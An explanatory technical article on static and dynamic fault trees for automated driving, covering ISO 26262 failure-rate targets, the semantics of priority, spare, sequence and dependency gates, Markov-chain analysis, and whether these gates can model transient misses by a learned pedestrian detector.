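# Dynamic fault trees for automated driving, and whether they can model failures of learned perception

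## What is a fault tree, and why was timing added to it?

A fault tree is a diagram of how the failures of individual parts combine into the failure of a whole system. The top event is the failure that engineers want to prevent. The basic events at the bottom are elementary failures, each with a probability or a failure rate. Gates in between specify which combinations of failures below produce a failure above. Bell Labs developed the method in the early 1960s, and according to Ruijters and Stoelinga (2014) in *Fault Tree Analysis*, its original purpose was to analyze a ballistic missile. Katoen and Stoelinga recount in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods* that Boeing adopted it for civil aircraft within a few years, the US nuclear regulator published a handbook in 1981, and NASA has treated it as a key technique since the Challenger accident of 1986. Carmakers use it too, and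 automated driving has given them a reason to want more than the original version offers.

### A tree for lost steering

Take a car that steers itself. Three computers, A, B and C, each work out a steering command. A voter passes on the command that at least two of them agree on, and a motor M turns the wheels. To keep the tree small, suppose that the voter never fails. The tree then has four basic events:

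```
Car loses automated steering      [OR]
├── M: steering motor fails
└── Too few good computers        [VOTING, 2 of 3]
    ├── A fails
    ├── B fails
    └── C fails
```

An OR gate fails as soon as any of its inputs fails. An AND gate fails only when all its inputs have failed. A voting gate fails when at least k of its N inputs have failed, here two of three. This voting gate is shorthand for three AND gates under an OR gate, (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C). Expanding the gate this way shows the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The four sets are {M}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. A set with only one member is a warning because that event alone causes the top event, as a motor failure (M) does here.

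In this tree, whether the steering fails depends only on which parts have failed, not on whether A or B failed first. Engineers call a tree with this property a static fault tree.

Probabilities pass upwards through the gates by simple rules, provided that the basic events are independent. For an AND gate, multiply the probabilities of the inputs. For an OR gate, multiply the probabilities that the inputs survive and subtract the result from one. For the voting gate, with the same failure probability p for each computer, add the case in which exactly two fail to the case in which all three do:

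$$P(\text{vote}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3, \qquad P(\text{top}) = 1 - (1-p_M)\,(1-P(\text{vote}))$$

(Applying the OR rule to the three AND gates of the written-out version would give a slightly wrong answer. Each computer sits under two of those gates, so the gates are not independent of each other even when the computers are.)

### Failure rates, FIT and the automotive standard

For hardware, p usually comes from a failure rate, λ: the chance per hour that a part which has worked until now fails next. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, assumes that this rate is constant. The time to failure then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that the part has failed by time t is

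$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is close to λt as long as λt is small. A constant rate implies a part without memory. A computer that has run for five years is exactly as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. Real electronics wear out eventually, so this is an idealisation, though a serviceable one for the middle of a part's life.

Since failure rates are tiny, engineers measure them in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Suppose each computer has a rate of 1,000 FIT and the motor 10 FIT (invented figures), and the car runs for 10,000 hours. The probability of failure is then about 0.00995 for each computer, 0.000295 for the voting gate, and 0.0001 for the motor, which gives the top event a probability of about 0.000395. That averages about 40 FIT over the 10,000 hours. The motor contributes a quarter of this, even though its failure rate is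 a hundredth of a single computer's, because it has no backup.

That result depends heavily on the computers failing independently. ISO calls failures dependent when the probability that they occur together differs from the product of their separate probabilities, and gives the example of two control units in one compartment that both fail when water gets in. Suppose a common cause like this disables all three computers at once, at a rate of 50 FIT, a twentieth of one computer's own rate. It adds 50 FIT to the top event, more than the roughly 30 FIT that the voting gate contributed before. An engineer who knows about the common cause can add it to a static tree as a fifth basic event under the OR gate, but the tree will omit any common cause the engineer doesn't know about.

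Under ISO 26262, whether 40 FIT is acceptable depends on the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers determine the ASIL by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the driver or others could still avert the harm. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than 10 FIT for ASIL D and fewer than 100 for C and B, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*. The target is only a recommendation for B, and A has none. Loss of steering with no attentive driver is clearly a D hazard, so the example car's 40 FIT is four times the limit, and the motor alone uses up the whole allowance.

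Fault trees are one accepted way to do this calculation, and they also help meet the standard's broader requirement for safety analysis. UL's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a consultancy's guide, says that ISO 26262 requires bottom-up analysis (from part failures to their effects) at every ASIL, but requires top-down analysis, which includes fault trees, only at ASILs C and D. The current edition is the second, published in December 2018, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) marks as due for revision. The third edition is a draft, and ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on its guideline volume, Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, on 14 October 2026.

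### What order and standby change

A conventional driver-assistance system can respond to a fault by switching off and leaving the driving to the human. A car whose passenger is asleep does not have that option, so its guidance system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working safely for a limited time after a component fails. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives ten seconds as an example. To meet this requirement, designers add standby channels and switches that activate them, and static fault trees model both poorly.

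Another design replaces the three voting computers with a main computer A, a backup B, and a switch S that transfers the steering to B when A fails. In the obvious static tree, leaving out the motor, the car loses its steering when A fails and either B or S also fails. An AND gate combines A's failure with the output of an OR gate over B and S.

If the switch S breaks on Monday and A fails on Tuesday, nothing brings in the backup B, and the car loses steering. If A fails on Monday, S hands control to B, and the car can still steer when S breaks on Tuesday because the switch is no longer needed. The same two parts have failed in both cases. A static gate's output depends only on which parts have failed, so it has to treat the two cases alike, and the cautious choice is to count both as a loss of steering. If S and A have equal failure rates, the two orders are equally likely, so half of the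 steering-loss probability that the tree attributes to the switch comes from harmless cases.

The backup raises a different difficulty, because B may be switched off or idling while A works, and an idle part usually fails less often. Katoen and Stoelinga express this with a dormancy factor d between 0 and 1. An active part fails within time t with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and a dormant one with probability $1-e^{-d\lambda t}$. If d = 0, the part is in cold standby and cannot fail before it is activated, which is when it switches to its full failure rate. If d is between 0 and 1, it is in warm standby. The probability that B has failed by the end of the 10,000 hours therefore depends on when A failed. A static tree cannot represent this, because it needs one fixed probability for B, independent of A. An analyst who enters B's full rate from the start overstates the risk again.

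Suppose A, B and S each have a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, B is in cold standby, and the period is again 10,000 hours. The static tree gives an average of about 19.7 FIT, nearly double the ASIL D limit. The average falls to 9.9 FIT, just under the limit, if switch failures count only when they come before A's and B ages only from the moment it takes over. The rates are invented, but the factor of two appears for any cold standby of this design as long as failures are rare. The static tree errs on the safe side here, but this error distorts comparisons between architectures because it affects only designs with standby parts. Ghadhab and colleagues cite an ISO 26262 requirement that the metrics be precise enough to distinguish between architectures.

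Joanne Bechta Dugan and colleagues ran into these problems with fault-tolerant computers in the early 1990s. They created the dynamic fault tree by keeping the familiar gates and adding new ones whose output depends on the order of failures or on which parts are in use. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail from left to right, and a spare gate brings in standby parts one after another. With these gates, a list of minimal cut sets no longer describes the tree's behaviour, so analysts usually convert the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that jumps between states at constant rates. For trees with hundreds of nodes, Katoen and Stoelinga put the number of states in the millions or even billions.

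The car industry started using dynamic fault trees late. Static fault tree analysis had long been part of ISO 26262 by 2019, when Ghadhab and colleagues, working with BMW, described the use of dynamic trees in the field as new.

### A component that can fail without breaking

Ghadhab and colleagues modelled a chain of blocks. An environment perception block turns data from cameras, radars and other sensors into a picture of the current driving situation. A planning block computes a path, and another block controls steering, brakes and powertrain. In their trees, a block fails when its hardware fails, when the buses connecting it to other blocks fail, or when such failures give it wrong inputs.

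In a modern car, much of the perception block is learned from data. A typical component is an object detector, which takes in camera frames and outputs a list of objects with their positions, perhaps twenty times a second. To make it detect pedestrians, developers collect many frames in which people have marked the pedestrians, then adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the marks. They don't write a rule for recognising a pedestrian. The detector's output for a new frame depends on those parameters, which in turn depend on the scenes in the training data.

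Such a detector can fail because its processor burns out. The burnout is a fault in the sense of ISO 26262, an abnormal condition that can make an element fail, and a basic event with a rate in FIT describes it well. But suppose that a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across the road against a low sun, and the detector does not report her, even though the processor has executed every instruction correctly. A frame in which the detector does not report an object that is there is called a *miss*. No part is broken in this case, and a new processor of the same type, running the same network on the same frame, would miss her too.

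ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because it addresses malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers it and provides the terms for describing it. The detector's weakness against low sun is a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness that can cause harm even though nothing in the function is broken. The low sun is a *triggering condition*, the circumstance in the scene that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency is present from the day the car leaves the factory, but it leads to hazardous behaviour only when the car meets a scene that triggers it.

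Engineers do draw fault trees for such events. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association that covers AI models, gives a driver-assistance system's failure to detect an obstacle as an example of a top event. It says that statistically sound failure probabilities do not exist for software functions, and therefore recommends using fault trees mainly to trace causes, without assigning probabilities. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which has no failure rate in the sense that a capacitor does, but it is less obviously right for a detector, because developers can at least count how often it misses objects in recorded drives.

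Even with a number for each miss, timing would remain a problem. The dynamic tree for A, B and S assumed that a failed part stays failed (a *latched* failure), that the failure rate doesn't depend on what is in front of the car, and that A's failure doesn't affect whether B works when its turn comes, unless the engineer draws a link between them. A detector may lose the pedestrian for eight frames and find her again when she steps into the shade. It may make no such error for a month and then dozens on one bright evening. If the backup channel also relies on a camera and a network trained on similar data, the sun may well cause both channels to fail in the same second. Can gates designed for parts that break once and stay broken describe temporary errors that depend on the scene, come in bursts and often affect several channels together?

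## What exactly do the priority, spare and sequence gates mean?

Whether these gates can describe a temporary error depends on what their definitions do with an event after it has happened, and a phrase like "fails in order from left to right" doesn't settle that. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2018), in *One Net Fits All*, define a dynamic fault tree (DFT) as a tuple with four parts:

$$\mathcal{F} = (V, \sigma, Tp, top)$$

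V is a finite set of nodes. For each node, σ lists its children in order, and Tp gives its type, such as basic event, AND, OR, PAND or SPARE. The last element, top, is the node whose failure is the failure of the whole system. The graph must contain no cycles, and only basic events may lack children. Ruijters and Stoelinga use a slightly different tuple, in which static gates have a set of inputs and dynamic gates have a sequence. In the formal definition, dynamic fault trees differ from static ones only in this ordering and the extra gate types.

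The car with a main computer A, a backup B and a switch S, which a static tree handled badly, now looks like this:

```
top: Car loses automated steering     [OR]
├── G1: No working computer           [SPARE: A, then B]
│   ├── A: main computer fails
│   └── B: backup fails
└── G2: Switch breaks too early       [PAND: S, then A]
    ├── S: switch fails
    └── A: main computer fails (the same event as above)
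```

Here V = {top, G1, G2, A, B, S}, with σ(top) = (G1, G2), σ(G1) = (A, B) and σ(G2) = (S, A). Changing σ(G2) to (A, S) would give a different tree, in which the car loses its steering when the switch breaks after doing its job. A has two parents, so the "tree" is strictly a directed acyclic graph.

### Gates as rules for failure times

Elderhalli, Ahmad and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4*, give every element a failure time, which is infinite if the element never fails. (HOL4 is a program for checking mathematical proofs, so the definitions leave little to the imagination.) A gate is then a rule that turns the failure times of its inputs into its own. With $T_X$ for the failure time of X, the simpler gates are:

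| Gate | Failure time |
|---|---|
| AND (X, Y) | $\max(T_X, T_Y)$ |
| OR (X, Y) | $\min(T_X, T_Y)$ |
| Voting, k of N | the k-th smallest of the inputs' failure times |
| PAND (X, Y) | $T_Y$ if $T_X \le T_Y$, otherwise ∞ |
| Priority-OR (X, Y) | $T_X$ if $T_X < T_Y$, otherwise ∞ |

A PAND gate with more than two inputs fails at the time of the last one, provided that the whole sequence ran from left to right. (Definitions differ on whether simultaneous failures count as being in order, which matters only when a single cause can strike several inputs at the same instant.)

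Suppose that A fails at 5,000 hours, S at 6,000, and B, which takes over when A fails, at 9,000. S fails after A, so G2 never fails and its failure time is ∞. G1 fails when B does, so the car loses its steering at min(9,000, ∞) = 9,000 hours. The static tree, A and (B or S), would give max(5,000, min(9,000, 6,000)) = 6,000 hours, which is when the switch fails, even though the car no longer needs it by then. If S fails at 3,000 hours instead, G2 fails when A does, and the car loses its steering at 5,000 hours.

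In the history where A fails first, G2 cannot fail after 5,000 hours, whatever happens later. Junges and colleagues call a gate in this condition *fail-safe*. The term is reassuring here because B is already steering. But the gate is fail-safe only because of the order of two past events, and nothing has checked that the car is safe.

PAND gates also differ from static gates in that an earlier failure of a part can help the system. Suppose the switch S fails at 3,000 hours and the backup B can run for 4,000 hours. If the main computer A fails at 5,000 hours, the switch is already broken and the car loses its steering immediately. If A fails at 2,000 hours, the switch still works and B takes over, so the car can steer until 6,000 hours, which is 1,000 hours longer. Ruijters and Stoelinga say this kind of behaviour often indicates a modelling error or a poor design, although the calculation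 is correct for the car in this example.

The priority-OR gate (POR) fails when its leftmost input fails before any of the others, which need not fail at all. POR (S, A) fails when the switch S breaks while A is still working, whereas PAND (S, A) fails only if A then fails too. An engineer could use POR to mark a car that still steers but has lost access to its backup.

### Spare gates: claiming and activation

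When a part fails, a spare gate *claims* a replacement and, as a separate action, *activates* it. Junges and colleagues illustrate both with a motorcycle that carries one spare wheel. One spare gate has the front wheel and the spare wheel as children, another has the rear wheel and the same spare, and the motorcycle fails when either gate fails.

Each spare gate uses one child at a time, beginning with the leftmost. When that child fails, the gate claims the next one in its list that still works and that no other spare gate holds. If there is none, the gate fails. For example, when the front wheel bursts, the front gate claims the spare wheel. If the rear wheel bursts next, the spare still works, but the front gate holds it, so the rear gate fails and the motorcycle stops. An AND gate over the rear wheel and the spare would be wrong here because it would not fail until the spare had burst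 too.

Elderhalli and colleagues list three ways a spare gate can fail when it has one main part and one shared spare. The main part can fail first, and then the spare fails in use. The spare can fail while idle, and then the main part fails. If another gate has already taken the spare, the failure of the main part alone is enough.

When a spare is activated, the failure rate of its basic events goes from its dormant value, dλ, to its full value, λ. The spare is in cold standby if d = 0, warm standby if d is between 0 and 1, and hot standby if d = 1, in which case it fails at the same rate idle as in use.

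Ruijters and Stoelinga work this into the spare's failure time. Let L be the time that the spare would last if it were in use from the start, and let a be the time at which a gate activates it. An idle spare uses up its life at d times the normal speed, so by time a it has used up da. If this is at least L, the spare has already failed, at time L/d. Otherwise L − da remains, and the spare fails at

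$$a + (L - da) = L + (1-d)\,a$$

If L = 4,000 hours for the backup computer and A fails at a = 5,000 hours, a cold spare lasts until 9,000 hours, the figure used for B above. A warm spare with d = 0.2 lasts until 8,000 hours. A hot spare fails at 4,000 hours, before A does, so the spare gate fails when A fails at 5,000 hours. If no other gate shares the hot spare, the spare gate fails once both parts have failed, and Elderhalli and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to an AND gate.

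In automated driving, the spare is more likely to be a whole channel with its own sensors, computer and planning software than a single part. All the nodes below the spare, down to the next spare gate, form its *module*, and activating the spare switches every basic event in the module to its full failure rate. A spare gate inside the module passes activation on to whichever child it is using. Ghadhab and colleagues use a spare gate this way for a fallback path whose perception and planning blocks stay in cold standby until the main path fails.

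Rauzy (2015), in *Towards a Sound Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees*, describes three mechanisms in a DFT: basic events change state, failures travel up the tree, and demands for activation travel down it. Static trees lack the last of these, which lets the rate of a basic event depend on what has happened in a distant part of the tree.

A spare gate can also claim a component without activating it. Junges and colleagues describe two radios, one of them a reserve, and a single battery that can replace either one's power adaptor. If the reserve radio's adaptor fails while the main radio is working, then under *early claiming* the reserve radio claims the battery immediately, and the main radio can no longer use it. Under *late claiming*, a spare gate claims nothing until it is active, so the battery stays available to whichever radio needs it first. Their definition uses early claiming by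 default, and an engineer who doesn't know that could easily draw a tree that gives the battery to the wrong radio.

### Sequence enforcers

A sequence enforcer (SEQ) restricts which basic events can fail. It has an ordered list of children, and only one of them is free to fail at any time. Once that child has failed, the next one becomes free. The SEQ does not pass on failures. It is easy to confuse with a PAND gate, which also has an ordered list of children, but a PAND gate's children can fail in any order, and the gate fails only if they fail in the order listed.

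If a PAND gate has inputs A and B, in that order, B can still fail first, which makes the gate fail-safe. Using an AND gate with a SEQ over the same events excludes histories in which B fails first. The AND gate can therefore never become fail-safe, and it will fail given enough time.

An example from Ghadhab and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of gate. A safety mechanism catches certain transient faults in a processor, so such a fault does harm only if the mechanism has already broken. PAND(mechanism, fault) expresses this order but doesn't allow for faults that recur. If a fault occurs while the mechanism is working, the PAND gate becomes fail-safe, and later faults can't harm the processor in the model, even after the mechanism breaks. If faults come a hundred times as often as the mechanism breaks, and both have constant rates, this happens in about 99 of 100 histories.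 Ghadhab and colleagues instead use a SEQ, which keeps the fault from occurring until the mechanism has failed, so the basic event stands for the first uncaught fault. They allow that a PAND gate might suit other analyses better. The SEQ fits a recurring fault into a language in which each event can happen only once, but this relies on caught faults having no lasting effect.

A part in cold standby also cannot fail until its predecessor has. ReliaSoft's *Sequence Enforcing (SEQ) Gates*, a manual page for a commercial analysis tool, describes a SEQ as "identical to a cold standby configuration". This is true for two basic events, A and B, that no other gate uses, because B's working life begins when A's ends in either case. Ruijters and Stoelinga accept replacing a SEQ with a cold spare only under that condition, and both Junges and colleagues and Ghadhab and colleagues reject the replacement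 as a general rule.

Replacing sequence enforcers with cold spare gates can change the behaviour when the gates share an input. For example, B may be allowed to fail only after both A and C have failed. Two sequence enforcers, (A, B) and (C, B), express this because B stays blocked until both have released it. With cold spare gates instead, B becomes active as soon as either A or C fails, because only one gate needs to claim it.

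A SEQ is harder to handle when its children are gates. Suppose a SEQ prevents two sensors from both being lost until A has failed. One sensor can still fail before A, and only the other has to wait. If the pair were a cold spare module, neither sensor could fail before A. Ghadhab and colleagues conclude that spare gates cannot model a SEQ whose children are gates. Junges and colleagues allow only basic events as children, because blocking a gate requires working out which failures below it would make it fail.

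Rauzy points out that people have read the SEQ in two ways. In one reading, the children can fail in any order, but a failure out of turn has no effect. This makes the SEQ a chain of PAND gates and removes the distinction between detecting an order and imposing it. In the other reading, each child becomes active only when its predecessor has failed, which is the standby reading again. Anyone who takes over another engineer's tree has to find out which reading that engineer meant.

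### Dependencies

While gates pass failures up the tree, a functional dependency (FDEP) passes them from a *trigger* to basic events anywhere else in the tree. When the trigger fails, all its dependent events fail immediately, so a dependent event X with trigger R fails at $\min(T_X, T_R)$. The FDEP itself never fails. *Fault Trees on a Diet*, by Junges, Guck and colleagues, gives the example of a railway crossing whose sensor system fails when two of its four sensors have failed. A disconnected cable is the trigger that disables all four.

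The formula for X is the same as for an OR gate, and Ruijters and Stoelinga say that OR gates can replace an FDEP as long as nothing in the tree is repairable. Ghadhab and colleagues disagree, and hold that no combination of other gates can express an FDEP in a dynamic tree. FDEPs also have a practical use in their models, where functional blocks in a car may feed data to each other in a loop, so that a failure of any one spreads to the rest. Modelling this loop with OR gates would create a cycle, which the definition of a DFT forbids. FDEPs avoid the cycle because the events they act on are leaves.

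In a probabilistic dependency (PDEP), the failure of the trigger causes the dependent events to fail with a probability p, say 0.8. In *One Net Fits All*, Junges and colleagues define a version in which a single random draw decides the outcome for all the dependent events and is never repeated. Ruijters and Stoelinga also list a persistent kind, in which the failure of the trigger raises the failure rates of the dependent events. Of all the elements in the DFT family, this is the closest to low sun making a detector err more often, but the failure rate stays raised after the sun sets.

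An activation dependency (ADEP) passes on activation instead of failure. Ghadhab and colleagues need it because they keep the tree for each computer separate from the trees for the functional blocks that run on it. An FDEP makes a block fail when its computer fails. But the computer is not a child of the fallback path, so activating the path would leave the computer's parts at their dormant failure rates. An ADEP from the block to its computer switches those parts to their full rates.

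### The gates as pieces of a Petri net

These descriptions can still be misunderstood, particularly when one gate is an input to another. To prevent this, Junges and colleagues translate each node into a piece of a generalised stochastic Petri net. A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which take tokens from some places and put tokens into others when they fire. An *inhibitor arc* prevents a transition from firing while a particular place holds a token. Timed transitions fire after a random, exponentially distributed delay, and immediate transitions fire at once.

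Every node has three places: Failed, Active and Unavail. Unavail shows that no spare gate can claim the node any more. Each basic event also has a place called Disabled. The pieces for the different gates join at these shared places.

| Element | Piece of the Petri net |
|---|---|
| Basic event | Two timed transitions, one for the active rate and one for the passive rate. Both lead to Failed, and a token there blocks them. |
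| AND | One immediate transition, which needs a token in the Failed place of every child |
| OR | One immediate transition for each child |
| PAND | Like AND, with an extra place, FailSafe. It receives a token if a child fails while its left neighbour still works, and that token blocks the gate. |
| SPARE | A token that moves along the list of children as the gate claims them, and ends in Failed when no child is available |
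| FDEP | Immediate transitions from the trigger's Failed place to those of the dependent events |
| PDEP | The same, after a random choice between passing the token on and discarding it |
| SEQ | Tokens in the Disabled place of each waiting event, which can fail only when the place is empty |

In the steering example, when A fails, a token enters A's Failed place. If S is still working, an immediate transition then puts a token in G2's FailSafe place. In G1, the travelling token moves from A to B, and a token appears in B's Active place, which switches B from its passive rate to its active one. When B fails, the travelling token has no further child to move to, so it ends in G1's Failed place, and the OR gate at the top fails at the same instant.

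The transition for an AND gate takes the tokens from its children's Failed places and puts them straight back, since a child may have other parents. Junges and colleagues point out that throughout the net for the common gates, each transition fires at most once and no token ever leaves a Failed, Active or Unavail place for good. Failures, activations and claims are therefore permanent. For example, B never returns to standby once activated, and the motorcycle's front gate never releases the spare wheel once it has claimed it. A PAND gate that has become fail-safe also stays that way.

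The definitions by failure time also rule out repair, because an element with a single failure time cannot recover and fail again. Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume non-repairable events in *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving*.

This is reasonable for a burnt-out processor, but less so for temporary hardware faults that a restart clears. Ghadhab and colleagues deal with those outside the gates. When they turn a tree into a Markov chain, they include a temporary fault only where it would immediately bring down the whole system. Anywhere else, the system returns to its previous state.

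Neither treatment works well for a detector that loses a pedestrian for eight frames, or 0.4 seconds at twenty frames a second. If an engineer enters "the detector misses the pedestrian" as an ordinary basic event, the first missed frame puts a token in its Failed place permanently. A spare gate above it would switch the driving to the backup channel and never switch it back, and later misses would change nothing in the model. If the engineer treats the miss as a passing hardware fault instead, it has no lasting effect in the model unless it causes an accident immediately, so the model treats two misses in quick succession the same as two misses a month apart. Rauzy's basic events can include a repair transition, which would let the detector recover. But a PAND gate then needs a rule for an input that recovers partway through the sequence, and Rauzy sees no reason in advance to prefer one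 rule to another.

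## How is a failure probability computed from a dynamic fault tree?

Treating failures as permanent makes a detector awkward to model, but it simplifies the calculation. If no part ever recovers, a tree with n basic events can change state at most n times, and an analyst can list every state it might pass through. If each failure also has a constant rate, these states form a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC). Ghadhab and colleagues define a CTMC as a finite set of states, an exit rate for each state, the probability of each possible next state, and labels such as "failed" that mark the states of interest.

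### Two components, four states

Take the gate PAND (A, B), where A fails at rate λ and B at rate μ:

```
Both work ──λ──> A has failed, B works ──μ──> Gate has failed
    │
    └──────μ──> B failed first (fail-safe)
```

In the fail-safe state A can still fail, but the gate can't, so the chain doesn't need a separate state for that.

At the start, the two failures race each other. Guck, Hatefi and colleagues (2013), in *Modelling, Reduction and Analysis of Markov Automata*, give the general rule for such a race. If the rates of all transitions out of a state add up to E, the chain takes a particular transition with rate r within time t with probability

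$$\frac{r}{E}\,\bigl(1-e^{-Et}\bigr)$$

Here E = λ + μ, so the chain has reached the fail-safe state by time t with probability $\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}(1-e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t})$. The fraction is the probability that the transition to the fail-safe state occurs before any other, and the bracketed term is the probability that some transition has occurred by time t.

The rest is subtraction. B has failed by time t with probability $1-e^{-\mu t}$. Either it failed before A, which is the fail-safe case, or it failed after A, which makes the gate fail. Therefore

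$$P(\text{A before B, both by } t) = \bigl(1-e^{-\mu t}\bigr) - \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\bigl(1-e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\bigr)$$

Elderhalli and colleagues reach the same probability without a chain. They add up, over every moment y at which B might fail, the chance that A has already failed by then:

$$\int_0^t f_B(y)\,F_A(y)\,dy$$

Here $f_B$ is the probability density of B's failure time, and $F_A(y)$ is the probability that A has failed by time y. Substituting $f_B(y) = \mu e^{-\mu y}$ and $F_A(y) = 1-e^{-\lambda y}$ gives the formula above. The integral also holds for non-exponential lifetimes, which the chain can't handle directly.

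### The same two parts under different gates

Suppose both rates are 10⁻⁵ per hour (10,000 FIT) and the car runs for 10,000 hours, so that λt = 0.1. The choice of gate then changes the answer by up to a factor of two:

| Arrangement | Probability of failure by time t | After 10,000 hours | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (hot standby) | $(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2$ | 0.00906 | 150,000 h |
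| Warm spare, d = 0.5 | $1-3e^{-\lambda t}+2e^{-1.5\lambda t}$ | 0.00690 | 166,667 h |
| Cold spare | $1-e^{-\lambda t}(1+\lambda t)$ | 0.00468 | 200,000 h |
| PAND (A, B) | as derived above | 0.00453 | undefined |

The AND gate fails once both inputs have failed, in either order, while the PAND gate fails only if they fail in one specified order. When the inputs have equal failure rates, the two orders are equally likely, so the PAND gate's failure probability is exactly half the AND gate's.

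Over 10,000 hours, the cold spare's failure probability is within about 3% of the PAND gate's. Both fail only when A fails first. Under the PAND gate, B can fail from the start, and in about 9% of histories it fails before A and leaves the gate fail-safe. A cold spare can't fail before A, so in those histories B can still fail later. This makes little difference over 10,000 hours because few parts fail in that time. Over a very long time, the PAND probability levels off at one half, while the cold spare's approaches one. An engineer who used a PAND gate where a spare gate belonged might not notice the mistake from the 10,000-hour probability alone.

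The warm spare leaves its starting state faster than the cold one, since B can fail while idle. The first failure comes at rate 1.5λ, and the surviving part, now in full use whichever one it is, fails at rate λ. Of the total of 0.00690, about 0.0046 comes from A failing first and B failing in use, and 0.0023 from B failing on standby before A. As long as λt is small, one approximation covers all the standby arrangements:

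$$P \approx \frac{(1+d)(\lambda t)^2}{2}$$

This approximation is 7 to 10% too high here, but it makes the pattern easy to see. Lowering a standby part's failure rate while it is idle can at most halve the risk of losing both parts, and it does so only when the idle rate is zero.

An AND gate with a sequence enforcer over A and B also gives 0.00468, as long as no other gate uses either event. B can fail only after A fails, and it then fails at its full rate, so the chain has the same three states and rates as the cold spare's.

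### Which question to put to the chain

The probabilities in the table answer a question known as *time-bounded reachability*: how likely is the chain to enter a state labelled "failed" by time t? For two components a formula is enough. For thousands of states, a common numerical method is uniformisation. It replaces all the different exit rates by a single random clock with a rate q at least as high as the highest of them. At each tick the chain either jumps or stays where it is, with probabilities chosen to reproduce the original rates. The number of ticks follows a Poisson distribution, so

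$$P(\text{failed by } t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qt}\frac{(qt)^k}{k!}\; P(\text{failed after } k \text{ ticks})$$

and the solver stops adding terms once the remaining ones are too small to matter. The cold spare is the simplest case. Both its working states have exit rate λ, so every tick is a failure, and the formula in the table is just the probability of at least two ticks.

Guck and colleagues compute the *mean time to failure* (MTTF) recursively. From any state, the expected time to failure is the average time spent in that state, 1/E, plus the expected time to failure from the next state. For the AND gate, this gives 1/(2λ) + 1/λ, or 150,000 hours. The PAND gate has no MTTF because half of all histories never end in failure. Ghadhab and colleagues therefore define MTTF only for chains that are certain to fail eventually, which includes all their vehicle models.

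MTTF is not very useful for a car, because most of the failure times it averages fall far beyond the vehicle's life. An MTTF of 200,000 hours is more than twenty years of continuous driving. Automotive analysts more often divide the failure probability by the lifetime, which gives the cold spare an average of 468 FIT. That average depends on the assumed lifetime as well as the design. Over 5,000 hours it is only 242 FIT, because the chance of losing two parts grows roughly with the square of time. Redundant designs can therefore be compared in FIT only if the same lifetime is assumed for each.

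### Why the number of states explodes

According to Katoen and Stoelinga, building the chain usually takes longer than solving it. With ten basic events, there are 1,024 possible sets of failed parts, but if order matters, there are 9,864,101 possible sequences of failures, including those in which some parts have not failed.

Few trees need all of those sequences. The model checker Storm, which is used in much of the recent work on dynamic trees, records whether each element works, has failed, is fail-safe or no longer matters. For a spare gate, it also records which child is in use. Starting with everything working, Storm lets each part fail in turn and updates the tree. Failures propagate upward, spare gates claim replacements, and a final pass from top to bottom marks an element as "don't care" if all its parents have failed or become fail-safe.

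The car with main computer A, cold backup B and switch S shows how much this reduces the number of states. Three events allow sixteen sequences. Once A has failed before S, the PAND gate over the switch is fail-safe, and since S has no other parent, its later failure is irrelevant. Four states remain: everything works, the switch is broken, the backup is driving, and the car has lost its steering. This chain yields the 9.9 FIT given earlier.

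### Making the chain smaller

The tree can be simplified before the program generates any states. Junges and colleagues wrote 29 rules that replace one pattern in a tree with an equivalent one, such as merging two stacked OR gates. The new tree must have the same reliability and MTTF, but it need not have fewer nodes, because the goal is a smaller chain.

Rewrite rules must preserve the effect of failure order. A nested PAND gate on the left can be merged into its parent, because PAND (PAND (A, B), C) is the same as PAND (A, B, C), but a nested gate on the right cannot. If the parts fail in the order B, A, C, the inner gate of PAND (A, PAND (B, C)) fails when C does. This is after A, so the outer gate also fails. The flat gate does not fail, because B failed before A. Katoen and Stoelinga report that rewriting raised the number of solved cases from 125 to 174 out of 183, with limits of two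 hours and 8,000 megabytes of memory. According to Katoen's (2023) slides, *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis*, a proof checker has confirmed 22 of the 29 rules, but that work left out spare gates and functional dependencies.

Redundant designs also contain copies of the same part. If four identical sensors feed one voting gate and nothing else, the chain only has to record how many have failed, which reduces sixteen combinations to five. Storm applies this reduction to identical subtrees, provided each connects to the rest of the tree only through a single static gate. Two sensors under a PAND gate don't qualify, because the gate's output depends on which one fails first.

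A third reduction splits the tree into independent *modules*, subtrees that share no events or dependencies with the rest. (These are not the modules under spare gates.) Two modules with 100 states each produce 10,000 joint states in one chain but 200 in two separate chains. If the gate above them is an OR gate, the analyst combines the two resulting probabilities with the ordinary static rule. Under a PAND gate, a single probability per module is not enough, because the gate's output depends on when each module failed.

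Katoen's slides give an example of these savings. In 2005 Boudali and Dugan designed a fictitious system whose Markov chain was meant to be "practically impossible to solve" without approximations. Storm's naive procedure now analyses the system in about a second using 66,001 states, and its optimised procedure needs 514 states.

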